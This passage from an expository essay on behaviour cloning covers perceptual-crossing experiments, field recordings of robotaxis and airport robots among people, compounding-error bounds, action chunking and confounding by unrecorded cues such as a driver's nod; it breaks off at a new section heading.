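- *A fixed object.* Only Alice can feel this one. Bob has a fixed object of his own somewhere else.

Bob's situation is the same, except that the decoy is attached to Alice's marker. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* compares touching the other person's marker to making eye contact, and touching the decoy to looking at someone who is looking away.

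Ten pairs took part. The experimenters told participants they would meet a fixed object, a moving object and their partner, but not how the moving object was connected to the partner. They asked participants to click whenever they thought they had met the other person. The table shows what participants touched, and what they touched in the two seconds before they clicked.

| What the participant touched | Share of touches | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to touches |
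|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's marker | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| The decoy | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
| The fixed object | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |

Two thirds of the clicks were correct, but participants clicked on each other more often than on the decoys only because they touched each other more than three times as often. Per touch, they were no more likely to click on the partner than on the decoy (last column). They could tell moving things from fixed ones, but apparently not a person from a copy of that person's movements.

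Lenay and Stewart's explanation is that people using such a device turn back when they feel something, to pass over it again. Suppose Alice is moving right, Bob is moving left, and their markers touch. Both feel it and turn back, so they meet again and again. Now suppose Alice touches Bob's decoy. She turns back, but Bob has felt nothing and carries on, and the decoy moves with him, so Alice soon loses it.

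Alice and Bob therefore solve the problem only as a pair. Alice doesn't have to identify Bob, because two people who each turn back after a touch tend to stay together. But if Bob is moving back and forth over his own fixed object and Alice happens to be 50 pixels away, his decoy will keep passing over her, and she is as likely to click as if it were Bob.

In a second experiment, with 20 participants, Lenay and Stewart added a different sound to each of the three things, such as a lorry's horn or a bicycle bell, and asked participants which sound belonged to which. In two of the four sessions, the decoy replayed movements recorded in an earlier session instead of following the partner's current movements. Participants identified their partner's sound correctly 65% of the time in the first session and 85% of the time in each of the two replay sessions. Whether the decoy was live or recorded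 made no significant difference, but the replay sessions always came last, so practice could have hidden a difference.

Once people could keep track of which thing they were touching, most of them learned to tell a responsive partner from a recording. The experience of meeting someone also seems to depend on both people. *The Feeling Is Mutual*, a later study with a similar set-up, found that people perceived the other more clearly only when each had recognised the other.

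These experiments show that people depend on partners who respond to them, but a model may still be able to learn to respond from records of people who did. Bob's track has the same shape as his decoy's, so it would not distinguish the two on its own, but a log of both people's movements and touches would show Bob turning back after he and Alice touched and not after she touched his decoy. A program trained on such a log by behaviour cloning could learn to turn back after a touch. If Lenay and Stewart have explained the result correctly, a program that did only this should keep meeting a human partner much as another person would. A log of two people tapping likewise contains each adjustment and the tap that prompted it.

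These logs are informative because the experimenters controlled everything the participants could feel or hear. Outside the laboratory, two people can move together without responding to each other. *Mirroring and beyond* gives the example of two musicians who play in time with the same metronome but cannot hear each other. Two drivers who slow down together at a junction may be giving way to each other, or they may both have seen the same pothole. If the log does not include the pothole, a model trained on that log may predict that one driver will slow down for the other on a road where there is no reason to.

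## Field recordings of robots and self-driving cars among people

Outside the laboratory, people meet machines without instructions and often without warning, and have to work out what the machines are doing. EMCA researchers have filmed these encounters, paying particular attention to the moments when people had trouble.

### A family at the kerb

In 2023, Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen published *The Halting Problem*, a study of self-driving cars in ordinary traffic. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), they analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, which enthusiasts had filmed from the back seat. Brown explained in an earlier talk, *The halting problem* (2021), that the project began with videos of Waymo's driverless taxis and of Teslas running a trial version of the company's self-driving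 software.

In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, wanting to cross where there is no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down. The two adults wave it on, but it stops right next to them and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car starts moving too, and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts an apology, explaining that the car is self-driving.

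The car's slowing looked like an offer to let the family cross, which the adults declined by waving. A human driver who stopped anyway would be insisting, and after 11 seconds the family apparently interpreted the car's stop that way. The car then drove off, contradicting the apparent offer, and the passenger had to repair the misunderstanding by shouting.

The car's two mistakes illustrate different gaps in logged data. A log of boxes and velocities would not record the wave. The same log would clearly show the family's first steps into the road, but the family was reacting to the car's long stop. Human drivers presumably seldom wait 11 seconds beside people who have waved them on, so a log of human driving would have few examples of what happens next.

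Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen's *halting problem* (unrelated to the one in the theory of computing) is that other people cannot tell whether a stopped vehicle is yielding or has stopped for another reason. If they wait, nobody moves, but if they go, the vehicle may set off at the same moment. In his talk, Brown compared these stops to pauses in conversation, which people use, for instance, to get attention. Drivers pause to yield, so others will tend to take a vehicle's pause as yielding even when its software has just failed to find a safe path.

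Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, reports that the cars most often responded to anything unusual by stopping, even something as slight as a traffic cone a little out of place or another driver who was slow to enter a junction.

### Cleaning robots in an airport

For *Walking with Robots*, Brown and colleagues recorded six hours of video of two cleaning robots, one chest-high and the other hip-high, in a large European airport. They picked 40 episodes of 10 seconds to three minutes, analysed them as a group, and transcribed 22 shorter clips moment by moment.

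In one clip, a couple and a mother with her child are crossing a hall towards a robot. The robot stops directly in front of them, though it would probably have been out of their way in time if it had kept going. Both groups stop too. After a few seconds they start walking around it, the couple on one side and the mother and child on the other. The robot then starts moving again, into the path the mother and child have just chosen. The mother pulls the child along, almost running, to get past.

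The robot needed to respond suitably to a detour that it had caused. It did not need a hidden cue, because the pedestrians' positions showed where they were going. When one pedestrian steps aside, the other normally adjusts to keep the space between them open, but the robot did the opposite. The episode illustrates the third gap, unelicited reactions, because a recording of the same hall without the robot would show people walking straight across.

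Another robot drove at a queue of three people outside a café, aiming for the gap between the first and the second. The man at the front stepped forward and the two women behind him moved back. The robot stopped and wiggled from side to side, and the second person widened the gap further. Eventually the robot turned away and went round the end of the queue, where the third person had to get out of its way.

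The robot's first mistake was to miss the cue that these people were queuing. A log of positions might have been enough to show this, since Brown and colleagues cite earlier work that recognises queues from how people face and how far apart they stand. The second mistake concerned a reaction, because the robot did not move into the gap that the people had opened for it. Hannah Pelikan, one of the researchers, says in Stockholm University's article that a machine should be able to accelerate quickly when people make room for it.

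Outside a busy toilet, the robot moved back and forth about a metre from the doors while eight people waited or went in. A woman came out and rejoined her companion, and the robot steered between the couple and their luggage, so they had to snatch their bags away. It finally stopped in front of the door. The robot lacked cues about what the place was for and whose bags were whose. Brown and colleagues call the ability to see at a glance what people are doing in a place *scenic intelligibility*. They argue that people do this by drawing on their own experience of waiting outside toilets and struggling with luggage, which a robot doesn't have.

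People may well do it that way, but that doesn't mean a machine must. A camera above the door would record many people standing there with bags and later leaving with them. From this, a model could learn where people wait and which bags not to separate from them without learning why they wait, so it would be less useful on a day when the toilets were closed.

Some cues could come from outside the recording. A robot was sweeping in front of an empty airport gate when a plane's passengers began to come through. It got stuck behind a luggage trolley in the middle of the crowd until a supervisor drove it away. The airport could have sent the robot the plane's arrival time.

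### Movements that others can read

From video of traffic in five countries, Brown, Vinkhuyzen and Eric Laurier identified five elements of motion that road users combine to make and accept offers, make requests, show urgency and display preferences. Brown lists them as gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Some everyday examples show how they work:

- *Gaps.* A driver in slow traffic who hangs back offers a place to a car waiting in a side road. Closing the gap refuses it.
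- *Speed.* Driver B offered A the junction by slowing down, and could have claimed it by speeding up.
- *Position.* A car that edges towards the middle of the road shows that it is about to turn across the oncoming traffic.
- *Indicating.* A driver who signals before changing lanes is asking the cars in the next lane for room.
- *Stopping.* A car that stops well short of a crosswalk invites pedestrians to cross. One that stops on it is in their way.

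Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a collision in Palo Alto in which a Waymo turning right stopped "within the crosswalk to yield to a cyclist". The cyclist rode into its side and ended up in hospital. It is unclear who was at fault, but the collision shows that where a car stops to yield matters, because the stopped car could also be an obstacle.

All of these except indicating can be worked out from a dataset like Waymo's, so a learner could find many examples of these movements in a log and copy them. But people may react differently when a machine makes the same movements.

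In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026), 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a self-driving vehicle, and a human operator had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved in those stops said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. In the model that best fitted all the participants' choices, a crash was only as bad as losing three seconds. Presumably the participants cared more than that about being hit, but trusted the vehicle or its operator to stop. We can't tell from this experiment how often people would do this on a real street, but a log of human drivers would be a poor basis for predicting how these pedestrians behaved.

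Drivers' reactions also depend on how the machine behaves. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) models how human drivers accelerate and brake when they meet an automated car at a junction. The human driver gave way when the automated car did not yield. When it yielded, the driver sped up early, then braked and waited before speeding up again. That pattern is consistent with a driver who was unsure whether to go first, although we cannot infer what the driver thought from acceleration alone.

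Brown and colleagues propose two further concepts for designers besides scenic intelligibility. *Sequentiality* means treating each movement as a response to the previous one and a preparation for the next. For example, a robot waiting for a lift should stand where people can see that it is waiting, rather than just stop nearby. *Membership categorisation* means recognising what kind of person someone is, or what group they belong to, and what such people are likely to do. A person in a queue and a person idling beside a door with a lot of luggage may both be standing still, but a cleaning robot should plan around them differently. The researchers leave it to others to implement these concepts in software.

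### What the recordings can establish

The airport robots did not learn to move by copying people, so their mistakes are not evidence against learning from logs. Brown and colleagues say it would be unfair to judge the robots on social skills nobody designed them to have. They instead use the robots as "breaching devices", which reveal people's expectations by violating them, as Garfinkel's students did.

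The researchers also chose clips because they were interesting. Their 40 airport episodes include some that went especially smoothly, but they picked the published examples to show distinctive problems. The people who posted the YouTube videos had already chosen which ones to share. Neither study therefore shows how often machines stop in confusing ways. The camera crew may also have made passengers pay more attention to the robots than usual.

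Video also shows that a car stopped but not why. The car beside the family may not have detected the waving, or may have detected it but had no way to use it. Engineers may also have written a rule that made the car stop whenever pedestrians were close to the road, which would produce the halting problem even in a car that had learned nothing from logs.

The recordings are better evidence about what a competent machine would have to do. It would have to recognise a queue, move into space that someone offers it, and recognise when a pedestrian has detoured because it stopped. A robot can be useful without these abilities. The airport robots mostly avoided collisions, the delays were short, and the airport considered them a success. Brown and colleagues reply that small frustrations accumulate, and that the success depended on cleaners who stepped in when a robot got stuck. Passengers also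 helped by getting out of the way.

### Robotaxis since the 2023 study

Driverless taxis are now common enough to test the older observations. By August 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). At a four-way stop, every driver must stop and the first to arrive normally goes first. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley recalls that a Waymo used to let the other driver go whenever there was a tie. Now it is more likely to go first.

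The change was intentional. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, says that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive, and that the company had been making its cars "confidently assertive". Engineers could therefore adjust at least some of the earlier hesitation.

In early 2026, Brown told Stockholm University that self-driving cars still take a very long time to decide at four-way junctions, and sometimes set off at the same time as another car, then stop again. Passengers in China interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) also found the cars overcautious and poor at judging what pedestrians and drivers intended, and complained that other drivers cut in front of the cars.

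A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused self-driving cars to halt on a large scale. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But a car sometimes asks a human for confirmation first, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so many cars asked at once that some were left waiting and added to the congestion. One rider, quoted in The Drive's *Waymos Just Gave Up*, thought his car had stalled because so many people were crossing. This illustrates Pelikan's remark that human interaction has no "time-out mode", because the people around the car could see only that it had stopped, not that it was waiting for an answer from a remote operator. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo then updated its cars to cross such junctions "more decisively".

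Other failures are of the opposite kind. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises a test in which a *Washington Post* columnist recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk. A year later, a pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo had started accelerating as soon as he was past its front. Accelerating that early gives the person in the road good reason to hurry, though it may not break any rule.

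*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that officials in Austin documented Waymos illegally passing stopped school buses at least 19 times in one school year. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, according to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. At least four more violations followed the update, including one in which children were waiting to cross and the bus had its stop arm out (*Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, Slashdot). These cases have little to do with subtle negotiation, since the law specifies exactly what drivers must do.

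An incident from November 2026 is closer to the airport queue. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a Waymo that tried to get around police cars carrying out a traffic break, in which officers drive in front of traffic to slow it down or hold it back. Drivers may overtake two ordinary cars travelling slowly side by side, but when police officers drive this way, they are instructing traffic to hold back. To tell the difference, a driver has to recognise who is making the movement, which is what Brown and colleagues mean by membership categorisation.

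It is hard to say how common any of this is. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found hundreds of documented incidents, including failures to yield to pedestrians and interference with emergency crews. Waymo replied that these were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. The company also reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). But crash figures don't include failures of negotiation such as an 11-second stop beside a family at the kerb. Researchers would need to know how many encounters the cars had, and how many ended in confusion, to tell whether stand-offs have become rarer since 2023.

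Engineers have begun to include the different things a stop can mean in their training data. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a method for training self-driving cars, supplements recorded scenes with questions and answers about what might happen next. In one scene, a large truck is blocking a junction, and the question is what it would mean if the truck paused halfway through its manoeuvre. The answer is that the truck might be waiting for clearance, completing a tight turn or yielding to someone out of sight, so the pause is not necessarily an invitation to go. This could help a car interpret other drivers' stops, but it would not help the car predict how those drivers will interpret its own.

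## How copying errors lead a learner away from its data

The robots and driverless cars in the field recordings had to deal with people who reacted to them, but a learner can also go wrong on an empty road. Suppose engineers clone a driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane. The copy steers slightly too far right and ends up half a metre from anywhere the driver had been. It has no examples from there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too, and may take it further right. The car and the road work as they did for the human driver, but the copy is now in different situations, which is the simplest form of covariate shift. Researchers have worked out in some detail how severe the effect can be.

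### How one mistake turns into many

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) describes the problem in terms of the situations that a policy brings about. The *state distribution* that a policy π induces at step t is how often each situation occurs at that step when π is run many times from the start. Averaging these distributions over all T steps gives d(π). For the careful driver, d(expert) puts nearly all its weight on the middle of the lane, while d(learner) puts some on the right-hand edge. Behaviour cloning makes the learner's average error small over d(expert), but the situations the learner meets when it drives follow d(learner).

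Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of an episode. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in a situation drawn from d(expert). Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The argument is short if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation:

1. Start the learner and the expert in the same situation, and let chance events such as gusts of wind be the same for both. Until the learner first chooses differently, the two runs are identical, so the learner meets only situations that the expert meets.
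2. Let εₜ be the probability of a different choice at step t in the expert's situations. These probabilities average ε, so they add up to Tε over the episode. The probability that the learner has departed from the expert by any given step is therefore at most Tε.
3. If the learner has not departed, it pays what the expert pays at that step. If it has, it pays at most 1 more. The expected extra cost of each step is therefore at most Tε.
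4. There are T steps, so the extra cost of the episode is at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

The extra cost can be this large. For example, an expert might have zero cost while a learner errs only at the first step, with probability Tε, which makes its average error rate ε. If that error costs 1 at every step from then on, the learner's expected cost is T²ε.

Errors usually spread more evenly than this. Suppose the learner errs with probability 0.01 at each step, and a single error puts it off course for good, so every later step also counts as an error. The probability that it is off course at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and the sum of these probabilities over all steps is the expected number of errors. The table compares this learner with one that recovers at once. The middle column uses Kääriäinen's formula for a sequence-prediction task, which Ross and colleagues quote. The formula applies to a learner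 that goes off course at one error and comes back at the next.

| Steps | Recovers at once | Next error undoes the last | Never recovers | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 | 37 | 100 |

With ten times as many steps, the learner that recovers makes ten times as many errors, while the one that never recovers makes about 70 times as many. Yet both would choose the right action 99% of the time when tested on recordings of the expert. That score doesn't measure whether a learner can recover from a mistake, known as recoverability, which depends partly on the task.

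### Longer episodes need not be so much harder

Researchers long took the T² as a reason to let the learner act during training, as in DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can do better. Instead of holding ε fixed, they asked how the extra cost depends on the number of demonstrations, n. Under conditions explained below, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

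J(learner) − J(expert) ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

N is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and R is the maximum total cost of an episode. If each step can have a cost of up to 1, then R equals T, and the guaranteed limit on the extra cost grows in proportion to T. Doubling the episode length then doubles the number of demonstrations needed for the same guarantee, whereas the older analysis required four times as many.

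The second step of the argument above adds up the errors one step at a time. Foster and colleagues improve on it by bounding the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an episode. The logarithmic loss makes this possible because its sum over an episode is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's whole sequence of actions. Training therefore fits entire episodes, and the chance of a departure falls roughly as 1/n, however long the episodes are. If that chance is one in 100, the expected number of errors is at most 0.1 in a 10-step episode and 1 in a 100-step episode, even if a departure makes every step of the episode an error.

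The older bound remains true. A learner that errs in 1% of the expert's situations, whatever the length of the episode, still faces it. But longer demonstrations also contain more examples, and under the right conditions the error per step shrinks enough to make up for the extra steps. There are four main conditions:

- *Logarithmic loss.* Simply counting wrong actions works as well if the learner reproduces every logged action. If training stops slightly short of that, the horizon can multiply the remaining error again.
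- *One policy for all time steps.* A learner with a separate policy for each step has T policies to learn, each from only n examples, and the quadratic growth returns. Practical systems almost always share one policy.
- *An expert that the model class can represent.* Some setting of the adjustable numbers θ must reproduce the expert's policy exactly. Theorists call this *realizability*.
- *A deterministic expert.* The expert must always take the same action in the same situation. If its choices are partly random, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with T² after all. It can also take four times as many demonstrations, rather than twice as many, to halve the extra cost.

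Foster and colleagues also proved that interaction cannot improve on this in general. For any method, even one that lets the learner act and question the expert, there are problems where the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's is at least proportional to T/n, even though each mistake does little harm. This can happen when important situations are rare. Suppose one road in a thousand is icy, and the expert brakes differently on ice. A learner that trains on 500 roads will probably never meet ice, whether it watches the expert or drives and asks for advice. Interaction can still help a great deal on particular problems. Foster and colleagues construct one where the expert's first move is very hard to copy but a wrong first move is easy to correct at the next step, and DAgger needs only a handful of episodes to learn it.

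Foster and colleagues tested the theory by cloning neural networks. Two of their tasks were Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure walks to the right by moving its joints, and BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots down enemies. They varied the length of the episodes from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the scores so that longer episodes did not count for more. As episodes got longer, the gap between learner and expert stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer episodes supply more examples. The gap grew in two other tasks, a little in a simple car game and more in one where the learner had to close a string of brackets in the right order. A longer string of brackets is a harder problem and requires a more complex network.

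In Walker2d and BeamRider, the conditions held by design. The learner had the same architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert exactly, and the experimenters made the expert deterministic by always using its average or most probable action. The results support the theory but don't show whether the conditions hold for recordings of people.

### When the expert is a person

Engineers can choose the loss and share one policy across time steps for any expert. The other two conditions depend on the expert, and human experts rarely satisfy them.

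The two junction encounters look identical in the log, but A accelerated in one and braked in the other, so A's behaviour appears random from the log alone. A traffic log also mixes thousands of drivers, some bolder than others, so the same situation leads to different actions even if each driver is consistent.

Realizability fails for a related reason. A went because B was looking, and no rule that uses only positions and velocities can reproduce that. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) even call human experts "inevitably non-Markovian". An expert is *Markovian* if their action depends only on the current situation as the learner sees it. People also draw on what happened earlier, their preferences and things the machine didn't record.

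The effect of a poor match between the model and the expert depends on how we measure the mismatch. If the best policy in the model class still errs in a fraction ε of the expert's situations, say 1%, the performance gap can again be of the order of T²ε, and more data will not remove it. Foster and colleagues recover growth proportional to T only under a stricter measure, which compares the probabilities of whole episodes. Cues missing from the log therefore contribute to the problem of unvisited states, because they leave errors that carry the learner into unfamiliar situations.

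### When actions are on a continuous scale

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for deterministic experts relies on the learner choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time. That is realistic for a choice between going and waiting, or for the next word in a sentence, but a learner will almost never match a steering angle exactly. As Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, a learner may estimate a curve very closely from examples and still be slightly wrong almost everywhere. If every slight difference counts as an error, ε is 1 and the bound T²ε is uninformative, so we need to know whether small differences grow.

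Simchowitz and colleagues prove that copying errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, where the effect of a small disturbance fades by itself. In the stable systems they construct, the performance gap between the learner and the expert after T steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the learner's error on the expert's own data, up to a ceiling. This factor is about 1.6 after 10 steps and 130 after 100. In some unstable systems the factor is 2ᵀ, which passes 1,000 after 10 steps.

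The proof relies on two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. In a simplified version, x is a vehicle's distance from the line it should follow, and u is the correction the learner applies. The next distance is 1.05x + u in one system and −1.05x + u in the other. The expert stays exactly on the line, so x is always zero in the log, and the learner cannot tell which system produced it.

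Suppose the learner corrects in proportion to its distance from the line, u = kx. With k = −1.05, it returns to the line in a single step in one system, but in the other its distance more than doubles at each step. The safest choice is k = 0, but even then an error of one centimetre grows to 1.3 metres after 100 steps.

This simplified system is unstable. In the stable systems, errors would fade if the learner did nothing, but then it would not be copying the expert. A smooth policy that matches the expert where there are demonstrations must, in one of the two systems, amplify errors where there are no demonstrations.

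The theorem for stable systems applies to every method that learns only from demonstrations, as long as the resulting policy is smooth, depends only on the current situation, and has no randomness beyond a fixed amount of noise. In an experiment on such a system, the cloned policy's performance kept getting worse during training, even as its error on unseen demonstrations kept falling. Choosing the version with the lowest error on those demonstrations would therefore have meant choosing one that performed poorly.

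These are worst cases. Foster and colleagues found no such growth in Walker2d, another task with continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's policy is stable and smooth and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

One way to spread out the demonstrations is to disturb the expert. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, add a small random push to each action during execution but record the action the expert intended. The pushes take the expert off the usual path, so the log shows how the expert gets back. The paper proves that, for smooth systems that the expert keeps stable, the learner's error then grows only in proportion to T, even if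 the system would be unstable without the expert.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by cloning trained programs. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, training on disturbed demonstrations worked about as well as DAgger, although the experimenters collected all the data before the learner had acted. It was essential to record the expert's intended actions, because training the learner on the disturbed actions instead was catastrophic. They also recommend keeping some undisturbed demonstrations, because a learner that trains only on disturbed ones may copy the expert's normal path less accurately.

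This method fills in unvisited states without interactive training, but someone has to apply the pushes while the expert is acting. Engineers cannot add them to existing drone footage of traffic, and few people would want a machine to disturb a driver's steering at a busy junction. Ordinary logs contain some recoveries from human mistakes, but few from mistakes that only a machine would make.

### Acting several steps at a time

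Robot engineers often use *action chunking*, in which the learner looks once, predicts a sequence of actions, and carries out several of them before looking again. Leading systems go as long as half a second to a second without looking. The usual explanation for why looking less often helps is that it reduces compounding error, because a learner that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to react badly to its own mistakes.

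Zhang and colleagues give this explanation a mathematical basis. If a system is stable without feedback, a disturbance fades during each chunk because the learner isn't responding to it. They prove that with long enough chunks, the total error stays proportional to the error on the expert's data, however long the task runs. Many robot arms are stable in this sense because a fast low-level controller moves the arm to whatever position the policy outputs. HalfCheetah is not stable in this sense, and chunking made performance on it much worse.

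In August 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested whether compounding error explains the benefit. In their main task, a simulated robot arm picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. Each learner predicted 15 actions from the last two camera frames, and the experimenters varied how many it carried out before predicting again from new frames. With 200 demonstrations by a person operating the arm, carrying out six actions worked best, and carrying out only one or all 15 worked worse.

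A program that chose actions from the current and previous states alone then replaced the person, and the learner now did best when it looked again after every action. Adding some human-like habits to the program, such as pausing, following a hidden plan and lining up the leg several times before inserting it, made longer action sequences best again. Three other simulated tasks showed the same difference between human and programmed experts.

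If compounding error were the main reason, reducing it should also have favoured shorter sequences. Zeng and colleagues tried this in two ways:

- *More demonstrations.* With only 100, even the learner that copied the simple program did best with four actions at a time, which suggests that compounding error mattered. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, the best length hardly changed.
- *Corrections.* In three rounds of a variant of DAgger, they took episodes in which the learner had failed, returned to a point before the failure, and had the expert continue from there. Each round added 40 corrections. The best length shifted slightly for the simple program and not noticeably for the one with human-like habits.

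The learner's failures suggest a different explanation. A robot that sees only two frames cannot tell how long it has been pausing or how often it has lined up the leg. If it chooses a new action at every step, it may hover or realign the leg forever. Committing to a longer sequence of actions gets it to the next part of the task.

A driver's hesitation could cause the same problem. A learner given only one second of past motion cannot distinguish a two-second wait at a junction from a ten-second one, but a human driver's patience depends on how long they have waited.

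Giving the learner a longer memory largely removed the need for long action sequences. With 16 or 20 frames instead of two, it did best when it carried out only one or two actions at a time. A real robot tipping a single pill out of a bottle succeeded in 75% of trials with two frames and eight actions at a time, its best setting for two frames. With eight frames and two actions at a time, it succeeded in 90%. Each setting had only 20 trials, so the difference could be due to chance, but the simulations suggest the same pattern.

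Zhang and colleagues found that chunking helped even when the expert was a program with no hidden memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that too little training data may explain this, which would agree with their own result at 100 demonstrations. They tested the effect of reducing compounding error on only one task, so its importance relative to memory could differ on other tasks. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, matched the performance of chunking without using it. Zeng and colleagues report that this study also credits chunking with both helping learners copy history-dependent experts and reducing compounding error.

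None of these tasks involved a partner. Long sequences would be a more serious drawback with one, because a learner that acts for a second without looking cannot respond to anything its partner does in that second. A longer memory would let the learner keep watching, but engineers have tended to avoid it because of causal confusion, in which a learner relies on something that predicts the expert's action but does not cause it.

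## Why a log cannot show how partners would react

The analyses of compounding error assume that the world follows the same rules whoever is acting. At the junction, however, what happens next also depends on driver B, who may act differently because a machine has replaced driver A.

Let s be the current situation, a the learner's action, b the partner's action in the same step, and s′ the next situation. Then

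P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_B(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

The last factor is physics, such as where two cars end up if one speeds up and the other brakes. The other factor, π_B, is the partner's policy.

Suppose B treats every car alike and brakes whenever another car is about to reach the junction first. B is then a fixed part of the environment, and the proofs about compounding error still apply. But it is hard for the learner to find out how B responds to moves that A never made.

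B's policy may also depend on the learner's. People who expect driverless cars to stop may step out in front of them, as some pedestrians did on purpose in the experiment on playing chicken with a self-driving vehicle. A learner could then copy A's actions perfectly and still get different reactions from B. The argument for the T²ε bound assumes that the learner's run and the expert's are identical until the learner first chooses differently, which is false with such a partner.

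### Seeing and doing

B can mislead a learner even if B treats everyone alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B intends to give way and nods in half of all encounters, but the log omits the nod. A goes only after a nod, and B then yields with probability 0.95. If A went without a nod, B would yield with probability 0.2.

In the log, B yields in 95% of the encounters in which A goes. But if a learner always goes, the probability that B yields is

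0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.575

Causal theorists distinguish between *seeing* an action and *doing* it. They write the probability that B yields as P(yield | go) when A is seen to go, and as P(yield | do(go)) when something outside the situation makes A go, regardless of what A would have taken into account. B's intention is a *confounder* because it influences both whether A goes (through the nod) and whether B yields.

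Behaviour cloning has the same problem. The cloned learner goes in half of the encounters, as A did, but it cannot identify the encounters in which A would have gone. When it goes, B again yields with probability 57.5%. More encounters of the same kind would not change this.

If engineers added a camera that recorded the nod, the learner could copy A exactly and B would yield 95% of the time. The learner would not need data on what B does when a car goes without a nod, because it would never go without one. It would need that data if it misclassified another movement as a nod, or if engineers wanted it to be more assertive than A.

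### Asking a model what B would do

A car that plans ahead has to compare moves, including ones that no human driver made. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) gives the example of a left turn, where waiting, creeping forward and accelerating each change how others respond. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) proposes training models to answer questions such as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" The model takes the scene and the car's planned path as input and predicts B's path.

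Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, show that the answer can be badly wrong even when no cue goes unrecorded. They simulated a human-driven car and a robot car, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car is travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5. Both normally follow the same rules, with some random variation. The car due to arrive first has priority, and the other prepares to stop. The human-driven car is due in 1.9 seconds and the robot car in 3, so the human-driven car would usually go first.

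Tang and colleagues examined how human drivers respond when a robot car carries out a plan to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second. They first estimated the response from encounters where a car following the normal rules happened to move that way. In those encounters, the human drivers always yielded and the cars never collided. They then made the robot car accelerate regardless of what the human did. Some drivers failed to yield, and those who did yield began braking much later.

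A car following the rules would accelerate like that only if the human driver had already slowed down, so its later movements contain information about what the human did earlier. A model that receives the whole planned path treats the human as someone who knows the plan in advance, whereas a real driver can react only to what the robot car has done so far.

Testing the model on recordings would not expose this error. In a recording, the car's later movements were responses to the other driver, so a model that uses them predicts that driver better. As Tang and colleagues point out, the misleading model will always score higher on prediction accuracy on a log. They propose instead measuring how much the later parts of the plan affect the model's prediction of the other driver's earlier movements. The effect should be close to zero, because nobody can react to something that has not happened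 yet.

*MotionLM* (2023) predicts all road users' movements step by step, using only what each has done up to then. This stops information about the future from leaking into the predictions, but the paper acknowledges that unrecorded confounders could still make them wrong. B's nod is an example. It comes before A goes, so enforcing the order of events would not reveal it.

### When a learner treats its own moves as evidence

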